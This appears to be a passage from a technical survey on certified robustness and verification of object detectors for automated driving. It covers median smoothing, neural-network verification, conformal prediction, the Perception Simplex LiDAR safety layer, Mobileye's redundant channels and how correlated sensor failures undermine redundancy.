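*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) certifies detectors against small changes spread over the whole image. The method adds random noise to many copies of the image and runs the detector on each copy. It converts each variable-length list of detections into a fixed set of numbers so that the runs can be compared, then takes the median of each box coordinate.

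A few wild outputs can move a mean by any distance, but they barely move a median. The noise also largely masks a small attack, so the attack can change the results for only a limited share of the copies. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *r* the largest total change δ that the attacker can make, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Write $q_p(x)$ for the value that a share *p* of the outputs on the clean image *x* fall below. Then

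$$q_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\; q_{0.5}(x+\delta)\;\le\; q_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *r* is half of σ, the limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Suppose those percentiles for the left edge of a box are 148 and 153 pixels. No attack within the budget can then move the median left edge outside that range.

The method works with any detector without retraining, and it limits the position of the box, which ObjectSeeker doesn't. But it doesn't help against a printed patch. Changing a 50 by 50 pixel patch by half the colour range takes a budget *r* of about 43, as calculated earlier for LipSSD. With noise of σ = 0.25, which already makes an image very grainy, *r*/σ is 172, and the limits become the 0th and 100th percentiles. The detector also has to run many times per image. Because the percentiles are estimated from a sample, the bound holds with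 high confidence, not certainty.

### Formal verification of box overlap

Formal verification tools calculate what a network could output for every image in a given set. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates the resulting range for each neuron. If a neuron computes $2x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges tend to widen with every layer because the calculation ignores how the values depend on one another.

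*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) extends this technique to intersection over union (IoU), which measures the overlap between predicted and true boxes. Suppose the tool proves that each edge of a predicted box is within 5 pixels of the true one, and the true box is 100 by 200 pixels. The smallest possible intersection is 90 × 190 = 17,100 pixels and the largest possible union is 110 × 210 = 23,100, so the IoU is at least 0.74. No single box produces both extremes, so the lowest IoU that can actually occur is higher. It is 17,100 / 20,000 = 0.86, for a box that is 5 pixels too small on every side.

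A verifier that tracks this dependence can prove more. Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, found that their method outperformed a simpler baseline on handwritten digits and on images of a runway taken from a landing aircraft. Both kinds of image are much simpler than a city street scene.

### The scale that verifiers have reached

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a YOLO-based benchmark included in the competition. The benchmark's designers replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network, trained it adversarially and gave it images of 52 by 52 pixels. Older YOLO models commonly use images of 416 by 416, which have 64 times as many pixels.

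The network outputs five candidate boxes for each of 169 grid cells. For each test image, a tool had to prove that at least one box would still predict the same object with enough confidence, whatever small changes an attacker made to the pixels. The proofs cover the network's raw output but not non-maximum suppression, which comes afterwards.

| Verifier | Cases proved, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| NNV | 71 |
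| α,β-CROWN | 61 |
| NeuralSAT | 52 |
| PyRAT | 40 |

None of the tools found a counterexample, meaning an allowed change that makes the network fail. The competition limited each benchmark to six hours in total, so a tool had at most five minutes per case on average. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds.

NNV's result calls for some caution because one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, and Kaulen and colleagues don't specify which method it used here. On a separate image-classification benchmark, a scoring rule that allowed for tiny rounding errors counted 19 of NNV's 190 reported proofs as wrong. The best YOLO result from a tool without these problems may therefore be the 61 cases of α,β-CROWN, whose team also designed the YOLO benchmark.

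Other verifiers make mistakes too. Another benchmark consisted of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof was wrong. NeuralSAT claimed 12 proofs and a tool called CORA claimed 18, while α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. A safety case that relies on a verifier would therefore need evidence that the verifier is correct. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that competitions should eventually require tools to output proofs that separate software could check.

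The difficulty of a proof depends on the number of pixels that can change as well as the size of the network. α,β-CROWN also proved 17 of 18 cases for VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but in some of those cases only a single pixel could vary.

### Certified position from a known shape

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) comes closest to the kind of bound that a braking rule needs. Its method computes a set that provably contains a camera's true position and orientation relative to a target of known shape, such as a road sign or standard runway markings.

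Before the vehicle sets off, the method divides all possible positions and orientations into boxes. For each box, it calculates every pixel the target could cover. When an image arrives, the method discards the boxes inconsistent with that image, then uses the target's corners to narrow down the rest.

In 100 simulated landing positions for each of three runway markings, the set always contained the true position. Its average size was between 0.16% and 0.64% of the original space. These percentages make the result look more precise than it is, because the space has six dimensions. If all six shrank equally, a reduction to 0.16% would still leave each with about a third of its original range.

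The set also contained the true position in all 138 real images of a warning sign for slow vehicles. The images came from an event camera, which responds to changes in brightness and picks up edges well. After basic noise removal, each image took about two seconds to process.

The proof assumes that the target is clearly visible, that noise never erases its edges and that no more than a set number of pixels are wrong. Ladner and colleagues set this limit for the real images by measuring the noise, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes more pixels than that. The method also can't locate a pedestrian or a fallen load, because it needs the object's exact shape in advance.

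### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a detector's errors on labelled examples to compute a margin that holds with a chosen probability. It works with detectors of any size. Scarbro and colleagues used it for the aircraft-taxiing shield described earlier.

A developer starts with *n* labelled objects that the detector did not see in training. For a braking rule, a useful error is the reported distance minus the true distance, since only overestimates are dangerous. To allow an error rate of α, the developer sorts the errors and sets ε to the one with rank

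$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With *n* = 999 and α = 1%, this is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 metres, the next object's error will be at most 0.8 metres with a probability of at least 99%.

If the new object comes from the same source as the 999 calibration objects, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 990th smallest calibration error.

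#### An average over cases

The 99% is an average over all the objects that the detector might encounter. For example, the error might exceed ε for 0.2% of objects in daylight and 16.2% of objects at night. If 95% of objects appear in daylight and 5% at night, the overall rate is 1%, so the guarantee holds even though the margin fails for about one in six objects at night.

The figure is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a calibration set of 999 objects, the true failure rate is typically within about 0.3 percentage points of 1%, so it may be somewhat higher than the developer intended.

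Developers can calibrate separately for day and night, but each group then needs its own labelled objects. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 objects per group, and a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999. Low rates matter because a safety layer checks often. At ten checks a second, a 1% failure rate means one failure every ten seconds on average, though failures would tend to cluster.

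#### Missed objects

The detector reports no distance for an object it misses, so the developer cannot calculate an error for that object. If the developer leaves missed objects out, the guarantee covers only the objects that the detector finds. Counting each miss as an infinite error includes them in the guarantee, but if the detector misses just ten of the 999 objects, the 990th smallest error is infinite, which makes the margin infinite and therefore useless.

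A developer can instead treat misses separately, using labelled data to choose a confidence threshold that keeps the miss rate below a limit. If the detector misses at most 3% of objects and the position error exceeds ε for at most 1%, the combined failure rate is at most 4%. However, a lower threshold causes more false alarms and can't recover every miss, as in the earlier example with four pedestrians.

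#### Attackers

An attacker violates the assumption that the new object comes from the same source as the calibration objects. If a patch makes a car seem 30 metres farther away than it is, that error can exceed every calibration error each time, and the 99% guarantee no longer holds. Calibrating on attacked images would cover only attacks similar to those in the sample. Fog or an unfamiliar vehicle could also invalidate the guarantee.

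### From a certified box to a distance in metres

The braking rule that uses ε needs every relevant obstacle to be on the list and every distance to be accurate to within ε. The guarantees compare with those two requirements as follows:

| Guarantee | What it covers | Does it rule out a miss? | Does it limit position error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | One patch of a stated size | For certified objects, unless it raises an alert | No |
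| ObjectSeeker | One patch of a stated size | For certified objects | Not in its main results |
| Median smoothing | Small changes across the image | Only if the limits keep a box on the object | In pixels |
| Overlap verification | Small changes to a given image | If the proved overlap is above zero | Indirectly, through IoU |
| YOLO benchmark | Small changes to a given image | Before non-maximum suppression | No stated limit in metres |
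| Certified pose estimation | A limited number of wrong pixels | No, it assumes a visible target | Yes |
| Conformal prediction | Cases like the calibration data | Only with separate calibration | Yes, at a chosen failure rate |

A guaranteed minimum overlap between the predicted and true boxes can also limit the error in estimated distance, but often only very loosely. A simple camera system can estimate the distance to a person of known height from the height of the box, since an object twice as far away looks half as tall. If the box is 5% too short, a pedestrian at 20 metres seems to be at 21 metres. A box with an IoU of 0.5 can be half the true height, which makes the same pedestrian seem to be at 40 metres.

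Xiang and colleagues tested a version of ObjectSeeker that guarantees an IoU of 0.5. It certified about 50% of VOC objects and 40% of COCO objects against distant patches. The main version, with *T* = 0, allows a box that covers only a sliver of the pedestrian, which could imply almost any distance. It also allows a box that is far too large, because IoA doesn't penalize extra area.

A safety layer could still use ObjectSeeker to establish that an object is present and another sensor to measure its distance. Proofs about classical LiDAR algorithms don't require a conversion from pixels.

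## Giving the safety layer its own perception channel

LiDAR measures distance directly, so a short geometric algorithm can find obstacles in its data without a neural network. Perception Simplex uses such an algorithm as a separate perception channel for the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues proved a condition under which the algorithm finds every obstacle above a certain height, and used it to calculate how fast a car can drive and still stop in time.

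### A simple component guards a complex one

The design builds on the Simplex architecture, which team member Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. In a Simplex system, a capable controller that is too complex to verify normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified one takes over when the machine comes close to an unsafe state. The safety argument depends on the simple controller and the switching rule, so engineers can keep improving the complex controller without a new proof.

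Perception Simplex applies this idea to the object list. In the test system, the complex part is Baidu's Apollo driving platform, which detects objects with neural networks. The safety layer finds obstacles with its own LiDAR algorithm and compares them with Apollo's list. If the list leaves out an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, the layer brakes; otherwise, Apollo stays in control.

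The layer therefore protects against missed detections but not against bad planning. If a deer jumps in front of the car and Apollo misses it, the layer brakes. Once Apollo detects the deer, the layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues chose this rule because hitting the deer may be the least bad option, and the layer cannot determine whether it is. Under the same rule, the layer might not have braked in the Tempe crash, because Uber's software tracked the pedestrian throughout but failed to predict her path.

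### Why the layer doesn't need to know an obstacle's class

To avoid a collision, a car has to stay out of every region that an obstacle occupies. If $x_t$ is the car's position at time *t* and $O_1$ to $O_M$ are the occupied regions, the requirement is

$$x_t \notin O_1\cup O_2\cup\dots\cup O_M$$

The combined region is the same whether $O_1$ contains a lorry or a mattress. The layer needs only the distance to the obstacle's nearest point and a line on the road that the car can't cross without hitting the obstacle. Height matters only for deciding whether the car fits underneath, as with an overhead sign. Overestimates of the distance need a strict limit, which plays the same role as the perception error bound ε.

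An algorithm that detects obstacles without classifying them can find an overturned lorry as easily as an upright one. But a safety layer of this kind can't make a car obey a stop sign, because the sign isn't in the car's path. It therefore wouldn't help against the stop-sign attacks that make up much of the research on physical patches.

### How the algorithm separates obstacles from the road

A rotating LiDAR has a vertical stack of lasers and records one column of points at each step of its rotation. The algorithm, Depth Clustering, starts with the lowest point in the column and works upwards. It calculates the slope between each point and the one below:

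$$\alpha = \arctan\frac{|\Delta z|}{|\Delta x|}$$

Here Δ*z* is the vertical distance between the two points and Δ*x* the horizontal distance. The slope is about 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical surface. The algorithm treats the lowest point as road. When the slope changes by more than 10° from one point to the next, the algorithm marks the upper point and every point above it as part of an obstacle.

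When two neighbouring beams hit the back of a stationary car, the slope is 0° on the road in front and 90° between the two points on the car. The slope from the last road point to the first point on the car is in between. The two changes in slope add up to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more, well above the 10° threshold. Two beams on a vertical surface are therefore always enough to exceed the threshold. A single beam is enough only if the slope up to it from the road exceeds the threshold.

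The algorithm uses only the positions of the points, so a printed patch doesn't affect this proof unless it stops the laser light from returning.

The beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller to catch two of them. If 64 beams were evenly spaced over 20°, they would be about 22 centimetres apart at 40 metres, and an obstacle 45 centimetres tall would always catch two. The exact minimum height rises and falls as different beams come into play. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper by the same team, therefore draws a straight line that is never below it. The algorithm always finds an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

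$$y \ge kx+b$$

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the threshold. The guarantee also has physical conditions:

- Every beam that hits a solid surface within range must return a signal. Fog, dust and rain can prevent this, as can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam. For the roof LiDAR in Waymo's public driving data, this means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.
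- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. For the same sensor, this rules out anything closer than 6.7 metres, so a car needs extra sensors lower down.
- The obstacle's surface must be steeper than the 10° threshold.

The proof covers only the separation of obstacles from road. The running system also filters out noise and groups the remaining points into obstacles, which reduces false alarms. Either step could in principle discard a real obstacle, and Bansal and colleagues leave a proof covering these two steps to future work.

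*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the condition from cars to air taxis, using a simpler and more cautious version that requires two consecutive LiDAR points on the obstacle.

### From obstacle height to a safe speed

Let *D* be the distance within which the algorithm is sure to find the obstacle, minus any safety margin. As in the earlier braking rule, the distance covered during the delay *L* plus the braking distance must fit within *D*. Solving $vL+v^2/2a=D$ for the speed *v*, with *a* as the braking deceleration, gives the highest safe speed:

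$$v_{\text{safe}}=\sqrt{(aL)^2+2aD}-aL$$

Take *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1 metres as illustrative values. An obstacle half a metre tall satisfies the condition up to (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.01 = 40 metres. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² after half a second, the safe speed is √(6.25 + 400) − 2.5, or about 17.7 m/s. The result depends heavily on the smallest obstacle that the guarantee has to cover:

| Obstacle height | Always found within | Safe speed |
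|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m or less | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 0.25 m (roughly a person lying down) | 15 m | 10.0 m/s (36 km/h) |
| 0.5 m | 40 m | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| 0.75 m (the back of a car) | 65 m | 23.1 m/s (83 km/h) |

Bansal and colleagues assume that a regulator will set the minimum height. Weather also limits the safe speed. By their rule of thumb, haze cuts the LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A 75-metre sensor would reach only 7.5 metres in haze, so the safe speed would fall to 6.5 m/s (23 km/h) with the same brakes and delay.

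For their own simulation, they calculated a safe speed of 17.71 m/s with an obstacle height of 0.75 metres, braking of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and a safety margin of 0.1 metres. This implies a guaranteed range of only about 21 metres, compared with 65 metres in the table, presumably because the simulated LiDAR had 32 beams spread over 41°.

The delay of 0.01 seconds is too optimistic. The team measured up to 38 milliseconds for finding obstacles and up to another 10 for comparing the lists. A real car also has to wait for the next LiDAR scan and for brake pressure to build up. With a total delay of half a second, the limit would fall from 17.71 to 14.4 m/s (52 km/h).

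Braking makes a crash less severe even when a car exceeds the limit. In the Philadelphia crash, a Ford hit a stationary car at about 32 m/s. Under the team's braking assumptions, a layer like this with a guaranteed range of 21 metres would have reduced the impact speed only to about 27 m/s. A range of 65 metres would have reduced it to about 17 m/s, even after a half-second delay.

### Tests on recorded and simulated roads

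The researchers ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's data. Of the 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 were far enough away for the guarantee to apply and posed a risk of collision. An automatic check counted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split into several boxes in consecutive frames, and concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing.

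This is encouraging, but the team reviewed its own failures, and the automatic check alone would give a miss rate of 2.2%. The same objects appear in many frames, so there are far fewer than 7,565 independent cases. Neither paper reports how many false alarms the algorithm raised on these recordings.

The check allowed the algorithm to overestimate distance by 10 centimetres plus 5%, or 2.1 metres at 40 metres. Subtracting 2.1 metres from the range in the half-metre example lowers the safe speed only from 17.7 to 17.1 m/s.

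In the simulation, the car approached a stationary vehicle from 10 to 100 metres away, at starting speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. The researchers deleted the vehicle from Apollo's list to create a miss. Across 2,400 runs in total, they compared the outcomes with an ideal case in which the car braked from the first moment, and with Apollo driving alone without the induced misses. Below 17.71 m/s, the safety layer did as well as the ideal case, though some collisions were unavoidable because the car started too close to the obstacle. Above that speed, the layer had more collisions than the ideal case.

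### Letting the safety layer use some learned outputs

Perception Simplex can make a car stop for obstacles it would have passed safely, because the safety layer has no lane data. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the layer use lane boundaries from the learned driving software. The layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores those farther away.

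Safety standards normally prohibit such a layer from using unverified outputs. To find which ones it could use safely, the researchers drew the driving software as a graph. An arrow from one function to another means the second depends on the first, so a fault can spread between them. The layer may use a function's output if no chain of arrows connects that function to the obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection meets this test.

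Perception Simplex does not let its safety layer share functions upstream of the obstacle detector, such as the preprocessing that prepares the detector's data. Suppose that preprocessing fails and the detector misses a car as a result. The safety layer still finds the car. If the layer used the same preprocessing, the fault could spread to it. Let $f_3$ be the probability that this happens, and $f_1$ the probability that a missed car then leads to an unsafe action. Sharing the preprocessing would raise the chance of an unsafe action from zero to $f_1f_3$. Perception Simplex also excludes functions downstream of the detector, such as planning, because these would create a loop that its analysis doesn't cover.

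A weakness of their definition of independence is that two functions can have no path between them and still depend on a common source. TransFuser++, the driving model used in the tests, detects lanes and obstacles with one network and the same sensor data, so a single fault could plausibly corrupt both.

For example, suppose a lane-detection fault by itself causes an unsafe action half the time, a missed obstacle does so half the time unless a safety layer catches it, and the lane fault misleads the safety layer 20% of the time. If both faults occur together, the probability of an unsafe action is 75% without a safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 55% with Synergistic Simplex.

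Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this increase but write that faulty lane detection introduces no new failure modes. That claim is hard to accept, because if the driving software misses a stopped car ahead and the lane detector places that car in the next lane, Synergistic Simplex only releases the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would brake.

The safety layer also sends information to the planner. When it finds a missed obstacle, it sends the obstacle's position and requests a new plan. It accepts the new plan only if the plan passes the safety check, and otherwise brakes. This step is easier to justify because every action the car takes either has passed the check or is the verified fallback.

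The main tests used the CARLA simulator, with ten runs per design in each of two situations. The researchers imitated a missed detection by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
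| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex (lane information only) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Lane information made the safety layer much less disruptive without causing a collision. TransFuser++ can't accept constraints from the safety layer, so the researchers tested replanning separately in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car got past an obstacle in its lane and completed the route in 29 of 39 runs. All the CARLA tests took place in clear daylight without other traffic. The researchers also assumed correct lane detection, so they didn't measure the risk that using lane information adds.

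### Moving obstacles, faulty sensors and wrong lanes

Both designs guarantee safety only for obstacles that are stationary or moving away. In the half-metre example, a car travelling at 17.7 m/s takes about four seconds to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 6 metres in that time, so someone well outside the lane when the LiDAR detects them can be in front of the car before it stops. An oncoming car at 10 m/s would cover 40 metres, which doubles the range the sensor needs.

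Bansal and colleagues argue that the assumption still suits highways with separated oncoming traffic. Their argument is reasonable for a vehicle ahead that keeps moving forward, but not for a slower one that cuts in from the next lane. The 17.71 m/s speed limit from the earlier simulation is also well below normal highway speed, so a car would need a better LiDAR for the guarantee to be useful there.

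The assumption that the sensors work excludes dropouts and corrupted signals, and therefore also attacks that feed false points to the LiDAR. The assumption that lanes are detected correctly is questionable in construction zones, where temporary markings can conflict with old ones. An attacker could also interfere with lane detection, as in the tests where projected lines changed the steering of small robot cars.

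### What to do when the channels disagree

Perception Simplex in effect brakes when either channel reports an obstacle. Apollo brakes for the obstacles on its list, and the safety layer brakes for any it detects that are missing from that list. The table extends the earlier camera and radar example, in which each channel independently misses 10% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes.

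| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two channels | 1% | 1.99% |
| Both of two channels | 19% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three channels | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Braking when either channel reports an obstacle cuts misses to a tenth but almost doubles false alarms. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 2% means one false alarm every five seconds. The layer could wait for three more scans before braking, but this would add 0.3 seconds to the delay and lower the safe speed in the half-metre example from 17.7 to 16.4 m/s. It could instead brake gently, at 2 m/s², when only one channel reports an obstacle, but the safe speed for such an obstacle would then fall to 11.7 m/s.

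Under the either-channel rule, a hiding attack has to fool both channels, but an appearing attack has to fool only one, and the attacker can choose whichever is easier to fool. A cloud of dust or smoke that reflects the laser beams may be enough to fool a LiDAR algorithm that ignores object class.

A majority vote among three channels protects against both kinds of attack on a single channel, but it can also overrule the one channel that is right. If only the LiDAR detects an overturned lorry at night, the vote is two to one for driving on. A majority vote therefore can't preserve the guarantee of Perception Simplex, which depends on braking even when only the LiDAR algorithm finds the obstacle.

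### Mobileye's two channels

*Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (Weißenberg, 2026) contrasts Tesla's reliance on cameras alone with the several types of sensor used by Waymo and most other manufacturers, and reports that all their vehicles have trouble recognising unusual situations. Using several types of sensor does not provide separate channels if one network processes all the data. An attack on the cameras can then still disable the whole system, as happened to Transfuser in the blurring tests.

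Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to carmakers, separates the sensors into two channels, one with cameras and the other with radar and LiDAR (*Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy*, 2020). Each channel builds a complete model of the surroundings, and the company ran separate fleets of development cars to make sure each channel could drive without the other. Both models then pass separately through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

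Mobileye also uses different algorithms within a channel. For example, the camera channel finds vehicles both by recognising patterns in a single image and by triangulating between several cameras. These methods share cameras, so they protect less against glare than a second type of sensor would.

#### The validation argument

According to Mobileye, the probability that the car misses a critical object is the product of the two channels' miss probabilities. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* concludes that each channel needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, whereas a system that fuses its sensors earlier would need hundreds of millions.

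The page doesn't give the calculation, but a standard statistical rule produces similar numbers. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in *N* hours, a company needs about 3*N* hours without a failure. Showing a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours. If two channels each fail at that rate, and fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million. Showing that directly would take about 300 million hours.

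The saving in testing depends on the channels failing independently, which 30,000 hours of testing on each channel can't establish. Mobileye also argues that the car can continue safely if one channel fails. In this example, the remaining channel fails once in 10,000 hours, so the car should continue only until it reaches a safe place to stop.

#### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Mobileye's more recent material describes three systems instead of two. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz from a 2024 event, proposes a two-out-of-three vote when camera, radar and LiDAR disagree about whether to brake hard. If each system fails with probability ϵ and the failures are independent, the vote fails with probability of about 3ϵ², or about three in a million when ϵ is one in 1,000.

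A vote doesn't work for questions with many possible answers, such as where the lane runs. For these, Mobileye uses a Primary system that proposes an answer, a Guardian that checks it and a Fallback that supplies an alternative if the Guardian rejects it. If only the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its answer and the car uses the Fallback's. If only the Guardian fails and it rejects a good answer, the Fallback's is still correct. At least two of the three have to fail for the car to use a wrong answer, so the probability of a wrong answer is again about 3ϵ².

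Mobileye explains that this method is the same as a majority vote when the decision is whether to brake. The car follows the camera if the radar agrees with it, and otherwise follows the LiDAR. The car therefore doesn't brake for an obstacle that only the LiDAR detects, whereas Perception Simplex would.

#### The public evidence

These documents explain the design clearly but do not report a measured miss rate for either channel or how often both missed the same object. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets two targets for the whole system. The system should go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and it should not take unreasonable risks.

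More evidence may come from public roads. Mobileye plans to launch its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027, according to *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (Popa, 2026). Crash reports from such a service would help measure the cars' overall safety, but only Mobileye's internal logs could show how often one channel detects an obstacle the other missed.

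## Failures that two perception channels share

In its testing argument, Mobileye multiplies the miss rates of two channels, and the result is correct only if the channels fail independently. A camera and a LiDAR can both miss a pedestrian who is far away or half hidden behind a van. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw makes two supposedly separate channels fail together. An attacker may also be able to cause one.

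### How correlation raises the joint miss rate

Suppose each of two channels misses a share *p* of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle with probability *p*². The correlation ρ measures the departure from this. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the channels always miss the same obstacles. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

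If each channel misses one obstacle in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle one time in 100 million. If the misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.01, which would be negligible in most fields, the joint rate is about one in a million, a hundred times higher. The chance that the second channel misses an obstacle the first has missed rises from 0.01% to about 1%.

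Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the channels. Cutting each channel's miss rate by a factor of 10 would cut the joint miss rate by a factor of 100 if the misses were independent, but only by a factor of about 10 if the correlation ρ stayed at 0.01.

A correlation of this size can arise even if neither channel affects the other. Suppose there is dense fog 1% of the time, when each channel independently misses 1% of obstacles, and neither channel misses any the rest of the time. Each channel's average miss rate is then one in 10,000. Both channels miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000 in fog, or one time in a million overall, so ρ is about 0.01.

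*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) separates causes of dependent sensor errors by how long they last. A low sun, a gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object can disturb a sensor for a few seconds, so one error makes another more likely in the next measurement. The weather changes over minutes or hours and raises or lowers the overall error rate. The paper found that test driving could demonstrate the reliability of a majority vote among several sensors if the sensors' errors were only weakly dependent.

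### How independence would shorten testing

Mobileye's figures rely on a statistical rule derived from the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* for a miss rate of *p*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* trials without a miss rule out a miss rate above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

In the earlier example, the direct test took about 300 million hours and each channel's own test about 30,000. Because either channel's test could pass by luck, each has to meet a stricter confidence level of 97.5%, which raises its length to about 37,000 hours. Together the two tests take 74,000 hours, about 1/4,000 of the time the direct test takes.

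Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated how many labelled camera frames would be needed to test perception for automated driving on German roads. They assumed that automated driving should be at least ten times as safe as human driving, measured by fatal accidents, and that testers would label one frame for every 10 metres driven. Even in their most favourable scenario, testing perception directly would take 1.5 trillion frames, which would cost €1.16 trillion to label. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million frames, but a correlation of ρ = 0.01 between the channels' errors would raise it to 37 billion.

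Getting the full saving requires showing that the correlation ρ is about as small as *p* itself. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as the direct test. Evidence about correlation comes from how often both channels miss the same obstacle, and those are the rare events that the team hoped to avoid waiting for.

### Neural networks that repeat each other's mistakes

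Gottschalk and colleagues also trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs of animals and machines. When the two networks had the same training data, architecture and method for setting their initial weights, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. When all three differed, the correlation was still 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Almost all of the reduction came from using separate training data.

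Next, they penalised the networks during training for repeating each other's mistakes. A very strong penalty brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty was more useful. It lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% to almost 94.5%.

To imitate different sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues gave five networks views of the same 3D digit from five angles. The average correlation fell to about 0.24. All five networks still misclassified about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% expected if their errors had been independent.

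These are toy problems, and two views of a digit have far more in common than a photograph and a laser scan. The experiments show that separate training doesn't guarantee independent errors, but they can't give a value of ρ for a car.

### Camera and LiDAR misses on real roads

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector (StreamPETR) and a LiDAR detector (TransFusion-L) separately on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether both detectors, one or neither found it.

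The first three columns of figures below come from their results, and the last two are calculated from those three. Because the detectors have different miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the term $p(1-p)$ in the formula becomes $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$.

| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
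| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

Within 10 metres, adding the camera to the LiDAR cuts the miss rate from 15.6% to 5.2%, which is still 1.8 times the rate expected if the two sensors missed objects independently. This ratio is higher than at any other distance, even though the correlation between misses is lowest within 10 metres, because a given correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when misses are rarer.

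These miss rates are much higher than how often a car would overlook obstacles. An object counted as missed if the predicted box, seen from above, overlapped the labelled one too little (an IoU of 0.3 or less), and distance estimates from a camera are often wrong by enough to fail that test. The labels also include largely hidden objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues point out that a different pair of detectors would give different figures.

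If a correlation of 0.16 also held for two channels that each miss one obstacle in 10,000, both would miss the same obstacle about once in 62,000. The second channel would catch 84% of the first one's misses, which is valuable but far below the 99.99% it would catch if the channels failed independently. The correlation for such rare misses could be higher or lower, because they may have different causes from the more common misses in the table.

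Poor object visibility is one cause of failure that camera and LiDAR detectors share. In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024), which also uses nuScenes, every camera and LiDAR detector did better on objects that were less hidden. However, the camera detectors depended more on an object's distance and apparent size, while the LiDAR detectors depended more on its speed and on attributes specific to pedestrians.

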